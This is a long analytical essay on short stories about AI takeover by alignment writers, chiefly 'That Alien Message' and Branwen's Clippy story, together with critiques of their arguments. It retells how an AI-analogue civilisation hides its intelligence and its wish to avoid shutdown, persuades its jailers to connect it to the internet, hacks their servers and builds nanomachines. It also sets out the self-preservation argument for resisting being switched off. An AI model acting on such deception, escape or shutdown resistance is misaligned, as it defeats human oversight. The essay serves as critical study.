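# Short Stories by AI Alignment Writers About AI Takeover

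## What are these stories, and who wrote them?

Since 2008, a handful of people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence have also published short stories in which an AI takes over the world. Most posted their stories online for free, alongside their essays. The two best known stories are Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) and Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), or the Clippy story for short.

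In Yudkowsky's story, a civilisation of very intelligent humans works out from flickering stars that its universe is a simulation run by slower, less intelligent aliens, and then outwits them. The humans represent an AI, and the aliens represent us. In Branwen's story, a model called HQU, in training at a large technology company, reads some old web text about a fictional rogue AI named Clippy, begins to suspect it is Clippy, and eventually wipes out humanity.

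The name Clippy is a joke that combines two references. Clippy was the cartoon paperclip in Microsoft Office that popped up to offer help, beginning "It looks like you're...". Paperclips are also the stock example in writing about AI risk, in which a powerful AI told to make them turns the whole world into paperclips because nobody gave it a reason to stop.

### The vocabulary

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. But developers, users and everyone else may want different things. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by a large group of experts, "misalignment" can describe a conflict with what any of these groups wants, depending on context. Which group is meant hardly matters for the stories, because no developer or user intended anything like what happens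 in them.

In a takeover, an AI system, or many copies of one, gains control of the world against human wishes. This is narrower than the "loss of control" that policy documents usually discuss, which the same glossary defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans could lose control through AI-caused disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Yudkowsky's and Branwen's stories also differ from what the glossary calls passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control gradually weakens.

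Superintelligence is a mind far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. People in the field have long disagreed about how fast an AI could reach that level. A hard takeoff, nicknamed "foom", is a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability within hours, days or weeks. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a post critical of the idea, credits its popularity to Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.

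*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025), is a forecast written as a story with dated events. In it, AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks in one year. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it plausible that this could happen up to about five times faster or slower, which gives a range of roughly ten weeks to five years. The decisive part of the Clippy story is faster still, taking about one week.

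The other terms concern how developers make a model, and only the Clippy story needs them. In pretraining, a model learns patterns from a vast body of text, mostly by predicting what comes next. As Kokotajlo and colleagues explain, a model that gets good at this also gets good at playing the part of any author, since that helps it predict what the author will write. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the training process assigns a number, called the reward, to what the model does and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Branwen's HQU learns in both ways at once, getting the idea of Clippy from the text and a motive for acting on it from the reward.

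### Two authors, two websites

Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has worked on the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s. He posted "That Alien Message" in May 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a discussion site that became the main public forum for alignment research, and the story moved there with the rest of his posts. He was writing almost daily when he posted it, as part of a long series on quantum physics, next to posts about how fast an ideal reasoner could have reached Einstein's results. Its first readers therefore met it mainly as part of an argument about evidence and inference, though it could also be read as a story about AI.

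Gwern Branwen is the pen name of a writer who publishes long, heavily referenced essays on his own website, many of them about machine learning. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, one of his best-known essays, discusses the theory that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a large enough scale. The Clippy story assumes that, if this theory is right, scaling up existing methods might produce a dangerous AI without a new scientific breakthrough.

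The story began as a reply in a LessWrong discussion thread. Branwen posted it separately on 9 March 2022, but that post now holds only the opening lines and a link to the full text on his website. He has kept revising that text. It includes a joke about Twitter as "the service formerly known as X", which he almost certainly wrote after the company changed its name in 2023. The current text is therefore not quite the one people read in March 2022, which matters when judging how much Branwen foresaw at the time.

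### The books behind the Clippy story

At the bottom of the page, Branwen lists nine works under the heading "Takeoff-related Fiction". Four come from professional science fiction. In Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991), an experimental drug raises a man's intelligence far beyond the human range. R. A. Lafferty's "Slow Tuesday Night" (1965) is about people who think so fast that they make and lose several fortunes in one night. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows a family through decades of runaway technical change. In Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), people ask increasingly powerful computers the same question about the end of the universe over trillions of years.

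Chiang and Lafferty were writing about human minds, so if Branwen borrowed from them, it was in how to handle speed. Both compress years of change into days or hours, as a story about a hard takeoff also has to. Branwen alludes directly to Asimov's "The Last Question". When HQU starts to see its own behaviour as Clippy's, it imagines Clippy "asking itself the last question", which turns out to be the Office assistant's offer of help.

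The other five come from people closer to AI research. One is "That Alien Message", so Branwen links his own story to Yudkowsky's. The others are a 2007 story by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, one called "AI Takeoff Story", "Tinker" by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and "Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth" by a LessWrong user named Veedrac. Veedrac's piece appeared on 2 April 2022, more than three weeks after the Clippy story. It cannot have influenced the first version, so the list is better read as further reading than as a strict record of influences.

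It also leaves out an obviously related story, "Friendship is Optimal", a piece of *My Little Pony* fan fiction about an AI that satisfies human values "through friendship and ponies". The Clippy story mentions earlier AIs named FluttershAI and Celest-A.I., and the second name refers to the AI in "Friendship is Optimal". Its author, who goes by iceman, commented deadpan on Branwen's LessWrong post that CelestAI is much more probable than Clippy.

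### Stories, thought experiments and forecasts

Many science fiction stories have an AI take over the world. These differ because their writers also write nonfiction about AI risk and use the stories to support claims about the real world. Yudkowsky says outright in the middle of "That Alien Message" that even the best human scientists extract far less from their observations than is possible. Branwen is more tentative, and suggests that "it might help to imagine a hard takeoff scenario" using only effects that machine learning researchers already know about. He is claiming that such a scenario is conceivable with known effects, which is much weaker than claiming it will happen.

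The other difference is that readers who know the field critique the plots in public, which happens to few novelists. The Clippy story's LessWrong post has about 120 comments. One reader who had already read many of the cited papers complained that he still could not work out how HQU was supposed to be built. Another, a professional cryptography researcher, disputed the story's account of how the AI gets its first money, and Branwen argued back at length.

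A thought experiment is a bare situation from which the reader should draw a conclusion. A story adds characters, events and a narrator. A scenario forecast is a dated prediction told as a narrative. These three kinds of writing overlap, and both of the famous stories are borderline cases.

"That Alien Message" is set up like a philosopher's thought experiment. It opens with the word "Imagine" and names nobody except Einstein, who is mentioned in passing. Halfway through, Yudkowsky stops the story, asks "My moral?", argues in his own voice for about a page, and then resumes with "The story continues". He needs the humans to go decades without building an AI of their own, so he has the hardware melt whenever they try. A novelist would probably have felt obliged to explain the melting, but Yudkowsky tells the reader that it isn't really important.

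The Clippy story is much more of a story, with a wisecracking narrator and a hapless, hungover researcher who has a husband and a paper under review. It is also somewhat like a forecast, because it includes calculations of computing power and a subtitle that describes its scenarios as grounded in current research. But Branwen sets it in "A.D. 20XX", and without a date nobody can score it as a prediction.

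Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a forecast, with "predictive accuracy" as their stated goal. They had first run about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than a hundred people. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says the motive was that he saw no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. But *AI 2027* is also written as a story, with an invented company, OpenBrain, and two alternative endings, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. A column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), described it as "rigorously researched science fiction". On Lawfare's podcast, Kokotajlo called it "a scenario forecast" and said the real future would probably differ from it in many ways.

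AI 2027 is written as a story, so its forecasters had to choose one year for events that an ordinary forecast would have spread over a range of dates. Many people took the title as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the forecasters added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, but that their median estimates, with half the probability on either side, were somewhat later. Other takeover stories also have to choose one version of events, but they have no author's note explaining what else the writer thought could happen.

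These kinds of writing also differ in how they can go wrong. Readers can check a forecast by waiting. They can attack a thought experiment by showing that its set-up differs from the real case in an important way. A commenter called titotal did this under Writer's post *That Alien Message* (2024). He thought it was a fun story but a bad analogy, because its humans have a whole universe to compute with while a real AI has only the machines people give it. It is harder to say what would refute a story proper. Readers can also more easily treat an invented event as if somebody had observed it, a mistake that LessWrong's regulars call using fictional evidence.

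### How the two stories have fared

Ruby, a LessWrong editor, featured the Clippy story soon after it appeared and wrote, "I hope that all stories even at all vaguely like this one remain fiction." A later reviewer on the site called it very influential and, despite clear criticisms, one of the best posts of its era.

LessWrong users also vote each year on which older posts have held up. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 168 of the site's 5,330 posts from 2022 got through nomination and review to the final ballot, where users could mark a post as good, important or extremely important. The Clippy story came seventh of the 168.

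First place in the ranking went to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a plain list of reasons to expect disaster, which Branwen links to at the end of his story. Alex Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target" came fifth, two places above the story. Turner argues that training a model with reward does not by default produce a model that seeks reward, which is what HQU does. Some users may well have voted for both Turner's post and the story, so the story's high place is decent evidence that users found it important, but rather poor evidence that they believed its machine learning.

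"That Alien Message" came out before there was any such vote, but people have kept using it. LessWrong posts that link to the story include one from 23 May 2008, an introduction to alignment from December 2025, and a contest in which readers had to decode an alien message. On 7 September 2024 the YouTube channel Rational Animations, which makes videos about AI risk and related subjects, released an animated version, *That Alien Message*. Arthur Frost substantially rewrote the text for it, and Yudkowsky reviewed the new script.

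## What happens in "That Alien Message", and what does it argue?

Yudkowsky's original *That Alien Message* opens on an Earth much like ours, except that gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140 on our scale. One person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, and schools teach calculus in sixth grade. One night, some of the stars begin to change, with a single star becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer every 1.005 seconds. The stars are scattered across the galaxy, but the changes are synchronized only as seen from Earth.

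### From flickering stars to a theory of physics

Most people think of a binary message, with bright and dim as the two digits. Some careful thinkers have doubts, since anyone able to alter stars could presumably have used "a big flashlight" instead. But the digits have a pattern. The first 32 differ from the next 32 in only 7 places, while two random strings would differ in about 16. After about four and a half hours, at the 16,385th digit, the sequence starts to roughly repeat.

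This suggests a picture arriving row by row. Each row has 512 cells of 32 bits, and each cell splits into four 8-bit numbers, much as a digital photo stores three numbers for red, green and blue. The flickering stops after 256 rows. The grid contains 4,194,304 bits (32 × 512 × 256), about half a megabyte, and takes seven weeks to arrive.

The picture is odd because neighbouring cells in a row resemble each other more than neighbouring cells in a column do. After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a "3+2"-dimensional space, meaning that three of its five dimensions behave differently from the other two. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes step by step under fixed rules. Because a theory can easily fit data that its inventors have already seen, someone occasionally shows a group of brilliant students only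 the first 32 rows and checks how well their models predict the other 224.

Ten years later the stars flicker again. The first 128 bits, which take about two minutes to arrive, rule out the automaton theories but fit small movements of objects in the 3+2-dimensional space. Another grid follows every ten years. Two grids show how fast things move, and the third shows how those speeds change, which forces a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as everyone expects.

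This is where Yudkowsky interrupts the story with his essay on how inefficiently even Einstein used his evidence.

### The escape

The story resumes millennia later. The grids now form a film of creatures with tentacles, who move objects and make signs to try to teach humanity the word "rock". People conclude that the senders are not very bright and that their Einsteins might match our undergraduates. They also conclude that our universe is almost certainly a simulation on one of the senders' computers. Humanity decides not to probe the simulation for bugs, in case that shuts it down. Instead, evolutionary psychologists plan how to persuade the aliens "to let us out of the box", and everyone agrees to play stupid.

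Readers who know the term "box" learn here, near the end, that the humans are in the AI's position. People who write about AI risk use the word for an isolated computer on which developers keep an AI, letting it communicate only through a channel they control. Many readers missed the parallel. One commenter under *That Alien Message* spent half the story wondering what the point was and was still completely surprised by the ending. Another realised only three paragraphs from the end.

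The aliens take another million years to explain how to signal back. By then most of humanity is in cryonic suspension, and Earth is run by nine cloned supergeniuses "known to work well together". In what the aliens experience as half an hour, the humans learn their psychology and persuade them to grant Internet access. The humans spend another five minutes on the aliens' network protocols, then easily break into their servers. They read a few physics papers, take about a century to solve the alien equivalent of protein folding, and send hidden messages to laboratories. They also use a plausible story and the equivalent of a million dollars to get a gullible alien to mix some vials that arrive by post. The contents assemble themselves into tiny machines, which build better machines, until humanity can act in the aliens' world at a speed it finds reasonable. Three days have passed for the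 aliens since they first spoke, and half a billion years for the humans.

In the last lines, we learn that the aliens had their own rationalists, who said there is a bound to how much information you can extract from sensory data. Yudkowsky says earlier, in the essay part, that he occasionally meets people who make the same claim. One commenter wanted the moral at the end, saying that many readers would otherwise think the story was over and leave. That's a fair worry, and another reader did give up about three quarters of the way through, but the closing joke only works on someone who has already read the essay part.

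### The argument

Some readers took away only the part about evidence. *SEQ RERUN That Alien Message* (2012), a page from a community project to reread Yudkowsky's old posts, reprints a summary from LessWrong's wiki. It covers Einstein, cryptographers and gravity, and leaves out AI and the escape altogether. With both halves included, the argument has roughly three premises:

1. Humans get far less out of their evidence than is possible in principle.
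2. There is a limit to what anyone can infer from given data, but it need not be anywhere near the human scale.
3. A mind that infers better and thinks faster than its makers can outwit them, even if they let it communicate only through a narrow channel.

The conclusion, which Yudkowsky acts out and never quite states, is that keeping a superintelligence in a box will not keep its makers safe.

His main support for the first premise is that mathematicians often build tools long before physicists need them, as Riemann did with the geometry Einstein later used. If the right hypothesis already exists, a few observations may be enough to pick it out. His boldest example, a superintelligence that thinks of general relativity within three frames of a falling apple, needs much more than this. One commenter objected that the story's humans are believable decoders only because they can compare the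 grids with their own world, which an AI would lack. Another pointed out that an AI with even read-only Internet access would have all of our accumulated knowledge.

Yudkowsky's standard for what is possible in principle is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, gives simpler ones more weight and updates on the data. No real machine can carry it out. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that a superintelligence would get close to this ideal, and says he would bet against it, though not at extreme odds. His argument only requires the AI to be well ahead of us, which it could be while still falling far short of the ideal.

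He also concedes that one more bit cannot, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that every hypothesis makes a firm prediction about the next star, and that hypotheses with a total probability of *p* predict "bright". The star brightens with probability *p*, which eliminates the other 1 − *p*, and dims with probability 1 − *p*, which eliminates *p*. The expected amount eliminated is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of one half at *p* = ½.

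The limit of half the probability mass per bit holds only on average. If 99% of the probability was on "bright" and the star dims, 99% is eliminated at once, but that happens only one time in a hundred. Yudkowsky left out "on average" when he restated the limit in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), so the claim there that each bit "can eliminate at most half the probability mass" is wrong if taken literally.

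Even with this limit, evidence adds up fast. Twenty well-chosen bits are enough to find one hypothesis among a million. One commenter compared a reasoner who eliminates half the remaining hypotheses with each bit to one who eliminates a quarter. By the same arithmetic, the weaker reasoner needs about 48 bits to do what the stronger one does with 20.

The second premise is plainly true. As Yudkowsky says, the power output of a supernova is bounded too, but a flame-retardant suit won't protect you from one. The premise is also modest. It implies that we can't rely on the limit for protection, but it doesn't establish how far beyond human inference any mind we could build would get. Such a mind may well run out of computing power long before it runs out of information. One commenter found an example in the story. The aliens' physics allows much more powerful computers than ours, so their proteins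 might fold in ways that no computer in our universe could simulate. Someone replied that the proteins needn't make use of the extra power. The story depends on this, and Yudkowsky gives no reason to think it's true.

The third premise has the weakest support, because it rests almost entirely on the plot. The narrow channel only lets the humans talk to the aliens. They still have to persuade the aliens to connect them to the Internet, and Yudkowsky covers that persuasion in half a sentence. Anyone who thinks boxing might work would want to see that step spelled out.

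It matters less than it did in 2008, when people might have expected an AI's developers to keep it offline. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* (2023), a podcast episode, Yudkowsky describes an alien civilisation of "a billion John von Neumanns" thinking at 10,000 times human speed. This time they "start out connected to the internet", so nobody has to let them out. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already searching the web by then.

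### Whose motives are these?

The best thing about the story is probably that the role reversal lets readers plan from the AI's side. Someone who is asked how a program on an isolated computer could hurt anybody may well have no answer, but the same person will have ideas at once if asked how a planet of geniuses, given plenty of time, would get past some slow-witted jailers.

The problem is that the humans in the story have human motives. Yudkowsky's only explanation for why they want out is a remark that so much power and so much stupidity together seem dangerous. They then start planning their escape, and nobody suggests doing anything else. In the comments, one reader suspected that in real life we would be happy to cooperate with our simulators, and another thought that most people would want to worship them.

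That second commenter also asked why we would kill our creators, but the story doesn't describe us doing so. It ends once the humans can act quickly, and leaves the reader to infer what the humans do next.

The story also assumes that humans stay united. In half a billion years, no faction decides to tell the aliens the truth. One commenter wrote, "Unworkable unanimous strategy, just sayin'". The plot partly explains this unity, since nobody can reply for the first million years and nine clones are in charge afterwards. Many copies of one AI model might also be more like the clones than like a human population, but a story about people can't settle whether those copies would stick together.

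Humanity also seems to be the first civilisation the aliens have ever simulated, as titotal pointed out in the comments on *That Alien Message - The Animation*, the 2024 post about the video version. Real developers will have worked with many weaker AIs before the dangerous one, and other AIs will exist alongside it, so people are more likely to get a warning. In titotal's version of the story, the aliens' first message threatens to delete the universe if its inhabitants try anything, because the previous simulated civilisation got people killed.

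The best reply to the complaint about motives is that the story only shows what a mind that wanted to get out could do, and leaves motive to other arguments. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, took roughly this position in the same discussion. He agreed that the analogy with AI risk is poor, but called the story a "semi-reasonable intuition pump" for why very superhuman AIs would be an existential problem if they were misaligned and there were no other serious countermeasures. The usual argument about motive is that almost any goal is easier to reach if you keep running and have more resources, so an AI could resist being switched off without hating anyone.

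I think most people should accept this reply as a defence of the text, but it works less well as a defence of the story's effect. Another commenter complained that the story seems to reflect what Yudkowsky really expects, including an AI that is "automatically malevolent". A reader who has enjoyed plotting the escape has also gone along with wanting to escape.

When Yudkowsky retold the scenario on Bankless, he added a motive. Humans are "glacially slow", so a fast civilisation would want its own infrastructure rather than having to work through human hands. This is better than nothing, but it still relies on what "you would want", and a mind that neither ages nor gets bored might not mind waiting. The argument also needs a listener who is willing to imagine being the fast mind in the box. The following month, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he had to keep steering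 his host back to that role.

### What the animation changed

People have rewritten the story at least twice. Alicorn's adaptation (2019) is about 8,800 words, roughly three times the length of the original. Arthur Frost's script for the 2024 video stays closer to Yudkowsky's plot but changes the part that readers had objected to most.

Frost makes the humans' escape a matter of self-defence. Once they realise that they live in a simulation, the narrator notes that the aliens could shut it down on purpose, and adds: "As long as we remain in their simulated world, we are in danger." The humans now have to hide both how clever they are and how much they care about not being switched off. This is the usual argument about self-preservation, told briefly. It explains why the humans want to be safe from the aliens, but not why they never try asking the aliens for that safety.

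The essay in the middle is also gone. Instead, old people explain to children how four grids, about sixteen million bits, could reveal the physics of another universe. They mention the limit on what each bit can do, again leaving out the qualifier "on average". Solomonoff induction and the falling apple don't appear. Neither does the melting hardware, so it is unclear why such a clever civilisation goes a million years without building its own AI.

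The timetable is shorter. The aliens are teaching "rock" after one thousand years and explain how to reply two thousand years later. The humans live about 3 billion times faster than the aliens, instead of about 60 billion. Forged emails between aliens replace the bribe and the vials. "The best and the brightest" replace the nine clones, which makes it a little harder to believe that they all agree for so long.

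One viewer who later read the original liked it but found its humans slightly mean compared with those in the video. The humans carry out much the same plan in both, but in Frost's version they tell the audience that they are afraid.

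## Could a mind infer the laws of physics from three frames of a falling apple?

In the boldest sentence of the essay part of "That Alien Message", Yudkowsky wrote that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". A Bayesian mind gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as data come in. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which matter curves space and time, and a falling object follows the straightest path available.

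Yudkowsky hedged the claim carefully. He said that general relativity would be "under direct consideration" by the third frame, though Newtonian mechanics might well be ahead of it. He added that the mind might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. Given his point about Riemann's ready-made geometry, the imagined mind presumably knows plenty of mathematics and lacks only experience of the world.

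### How a short theory could win

Solomonoff induction, Yudkowsky's standard for ideal reasoning, works roughly as follows. It starts with every computer program that prints a string of bits, written in a format where no complete program is the beginning of another. A program ℓ bits long gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. When data arrive, the method discards every program whose output doesn't begin with those data, then rescales the remaining weights to add up to one. Each program's rescaled weight is its probability. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the sum of the probabilities of the programs that print a 1 next.

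If two programs both fit the data and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one is 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable. More data can't change that ratio unless one of the programs makes a wrong prediction.

Three uncompressed frames of high-definition video hold about 149 million bits (1920 × 1080 pixels × 24 bits × 3 frames), so a program that simply stores them must be about that long. One LessWrong commenter guessed that general relativity fits into less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. If so, a program containing the theory would be shorter than the stored copy if the theory shortened the rest of the description by more than 8,000 bits, which seems a small saving out of 149 million.

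A program in which things on the screen accelerate downwards at a constant rate is a stronger rival to general relativity than a stored copy of the frames. It reproduces the apple's motion just as well as general relativity does, and it is far shorter. Suppose that general relativity, together with a planet to curve spacetime, takes 1,000 more bits than this program and predicts nothing extra about these frames. General relativity is then 2^1000 times less probable, and a sharper camera would not change that.

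An ideal reasoner using Solomonoff induction starts with every computable hypothesis, so it is considering general relativity before it sees any frames. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore trivially true of such a reasoner, regardless of what the frames show. The claim is only interesting for a mind that can consider a limited number of hypotheses, because three frames of a falling apple might or might not lead that mind to include general relativity among them.

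A limited mind can't find the theory by trying every possibility. There are about 10^30 programs of just 100 bits, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. The mind has to start with promising ideas and build on them, which is why Riemann matters to Yudkowsky's argument. A mind that already knows curved geometry well may need only a few more steps to reach general relativity.

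### The physicist's objections

In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the passage that ran to about 3,000 words. He took the claim to mean that Newtonian gravity should be near the top of the mind's list of hypotheses after three frames, and that one picture of an apple and one of grass should make general relativity decently likely. He set aside the weaker reading, in which the mind just comes up with the equations while playing with mathematics, because a monkey on a typewriter could write them down too, and he cared whether the mind could use what it had learned.

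He conceded that a clever enough mind could infer a fair amount. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks near the middle of the red patch move further than those near its edge, and some marks disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. The mind could conclude from this that it is looking at a solid three-dimensional object. With a third frame, it could notice that the object's speed changes.

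Measuring the apple's acceleration takes at least three frames. At 30 frames per second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen about 0.5 cm by the second and 2.2 cm by the third. The difference between the distances it falls in the two intervals gives one measurement of acceleration. Checking whether the acceleration is constant takes a fourth frame. The mind also doesn't know the frame rate or the apple's size, so it can't convert its measurement into metres and seconds.

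More video would show that the acceleration is constant, but titotal argued that extra frames would soon add little, because the mind could predict almost everything in frame 2,001 from the first 2,000. Many causes could produce a constant acceleration. The camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or act on some hidden property similar to electric charge. Objects might just accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation, by contrast, needs an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view.

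One reader replied that any intelligent mind will imagine a universe larger than the frame, and that planets are not a very strange idea once you have thought of masses attracting each other. That's reasonable, but the mind would still have to choose the right law of attraction. titotal asked why the force should weaken with the square of the distance rather than the cube, or depend on distance at all. The inverse square is a natural guess in three dimensions, and he agreed in the comments that it would be worth considering, but he still wanted to know where the evidence was. Over a fall of 2.2 cm, Newton's law implies that the apple's acceleration increases by about seven parts in a billion, which no webcam could detect.

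The pictures don't show mass either. Another reader pointed out that, for all the mind knows, the apple could be something like a helium balloon. The same problem applies to the grass, because how a blade bends depends on its density, its weight and whatever holds it up, and the mind knows none of these.

### Two apples, half a metre apart

If masses attract each other, two apples should too, so perhaps the mind could see the law at work between them. Take two apples of 0.1 kg each, 0.5 m apart. Newton's law gives a force of

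F = G*m*₁*m*₂/*r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives its acceleration, about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². titotal has roughly the right force, but his published acceleration is about ten times too small, apparently because he didn't divide by 0.1. The mistake carries over into his other figures.

| | titotal | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Force on each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² N | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² N |
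| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance moved in 10 seconds | 1 ångström | 13 ångströms |
| Time until they collide, with no other forces | 5 days | 1.2 days |

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a hydrogen atom, so the correction makes no difference to his conclusion. Three frames last a fifteenth of a second. In that time each apple moves about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ m towards the other, less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. If the webcam's view is a metre wide, one pixel covers about half a millimetre, roughly nine billion times as far. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the gravitational pull between the two apples.

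Averaging over a huge number of videos might not help. Two apples side by side change the flow of air around them, and titotal noted that this could nudge them together just as gravity would. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, he needed a ball of about 160 kg, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts, a setup that would not arise by accident.

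Evidence that favours general relativity over Newton is even harder to get, and a webcam pointed at an apple will not record either of the classic examples. These are a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds per century (titotal gives 38, an older estimate) and the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds as it grazes the Sun, which astronomers confirmed during an eclipse.

Still, titotal is probably too hard on the mind in one respect. He treats the fact that two apples of different mass fall at the same rate as evidence against Newtonian gravity, but that is what you would expect if falling objects follow paths through curved space-time. His accelerating spaceship is also very close to Einstein's starting point, the idea that someone in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration. A mind that noticed the spaceship explanation and knew Riemann's geometry would have two of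 the main ingredients of general relativity.

Einstein also knew from electromagnetism that the speed of light is the same for every observer, which a mind with only three frames would not know. In the comments, titotal accepted that general relativity could count as the simplest theory for someone who knew everything Einstein did, but argued that a mind with three frames lacks that knowledge.

### What defenders said

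Near the end of his post, titotal revealed that the pictures of an apple and of grass he had asked readers to think about were computer-generated. The code behind them contained neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity, so nobody could have derived either theory from the pictures.

This argument works well against the idea that a mind could *derive* the laws of physics from anything that looks like an apple, but less well against the idea that it might *consider* them. One reader argued that somebody must have made the picture and chosen to show it, so a good theory of the picture also has to allow for a world with picture-makers in it. The mind would then be reasoning about the world outside the image, where general relativity does hold.

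Others complained that real photographs contain much more than a falling red dot. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, one programmer had described how he thought even a smart human could start with the raw data of a single frame. The person could notice that the numbers nearly repeat at regular intervals, infer a grid with three values in each cell, and guess that the grid is a flat projection of a three-dimensional scene. The coloured fringes that a lens leaves around edges could then help them work out that the three values measure the same kind of thing at different frequencies. If the apple was in sunlight, they could notice that the brightness at those frequencies fits the formula for light from a hot body. With a sensitive enough camera, they might even work out some quantum mechanics.

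Another commenter called this absurd, because the programmer already knew the answer and was working backwards from it, while the mind wouldn't know what shape an edge ought to be. Somebody else pointed out that real video files are compressed and look nothing like a neat grid. titotal later added that three colour values per pixel don't amount to a spectrum. Light is still the best starting point, since a mind that somehow got from optics to the equations of electromagnetism would be well on its way to special relativity. But it would learn this from the light on the apple's skin, and the fall would hardly matter.

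Other commenters said that titotal had imagined a bright physics student when he should have imagined something close to Solomonoff induction. On this view, you should compare the length of the laws of physics with the amount of information in the images. The commenter who argued for this most strongly admitted that he hadn't carried out the method he was recommending.

It is harder to carry out than it sounds, because a complete hypothesis has to produce the actual pixels. Besides the laws, it needs what one commenter called "bridge rules", which specify that there is a planet, that it has apples and that a camera is pointing at one. He expected these rules to take far more bits than the laws, so he thought the ideal reasoner might prefer more complicated laws with a simpler link to the pixels. His opponent guessed that a megabyte of bridge rules could be enough.

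Nobody knows whether three frames would be enough. Picking out one cubic millimetre and one thirtieth of a second in the observable universe takes only about 360 bits, which favours those who think they would be. But many events in quantum mechanics are random, so a program based on it would also have to specify the random events that led to this planet and this apple. Even with such a program, no mind running on a physical computer could simulate all that.

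The last defence is that general relativity isn't as complicated as it looks. Einstein's field equations fit on one line, and one commenter suspected that Newton's theory seems much simpler only because of how humans learn physics. titotal replied that the equations get ugly as soon as you expand them, and that anyone programming a falling apple would just write *F* = *mg*. The commenter answered that a theory can be short to state but slow to compute, and that Solomonoff induction weights theories only by how short they are to state. He seems right about that, but he also said that he was deliberately not defending the three-frame claim, and that Yudkowsky sometimes makes much stronger claims than his larger point needs.

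A superintelligence that had explored mathematics for long enough might well have the equations of general relativity on a long list of possible laws, but the apple would probably have done little to put them there, and three frames would give the superintelligence no reason to prefer them to much simpler laws. This does little to weaken the larger argument in "That Alien Message" because, as titotal himself wrote, no real AI would be anywhere near as constrained as the one in his post.

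### Readers try some decoding

In mid-2022, after that earlier discussion, one LessWrong user ran an experiment. The user posted a binary file with a cover story about a friend at NASA. The site's readers had two weeks to work out what program had generated the file, and they did it in two days.

The file held 2,095 numbers of 64 bits each, or about 134,000 bits. The program that generated it began with a queue of three numbers, 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. At each step it took the two numbers at the front, *x* and *y*, and added *xy* + 1, *x* − *y* and *y* − *x* to the back. If the absolute value of *x* or *y* was greater than 2, it instead halved the front number and moved it to the back. One participant realised that the file used the standard format in which computers store decimals. Several people noticed patterns, such as numbers followed by their negatives, and another reader then wrote a program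 of under twenty lines that reproduced the file exactly.

The organiser counted this as a point for intelligence, but thought the puzzle had been a little too easy and regretted using such a familiar encoding. A bigger difference from the apple is that the file was a complete and noiseless record of the process that made it. Nobody can find the curvature of space-time by comparing pixels, but people could find the file's rule by comparing its numbers, because each new number depended on at most two earlier ones.

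The harder sequel, *Challenge*, came soon afterwards. Its generator was about as long and complex as the first, but used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, and took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. The person who set it said they would be shocked if anyone solved it. By May 2024 nobody had posted a solution in the comments. This isn't strong evidence about what people can do, since one reader thought many people had used up their effort and interest on the first contest.

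The generators for the two puzzles were about equally long, so Solomonoff induction would have given them broadly similar prior weights. However, one takes far more computation to find and check, which matters to any reasoner with limited computing power. Arguments based only on the number of bits in a message leave out this difference.

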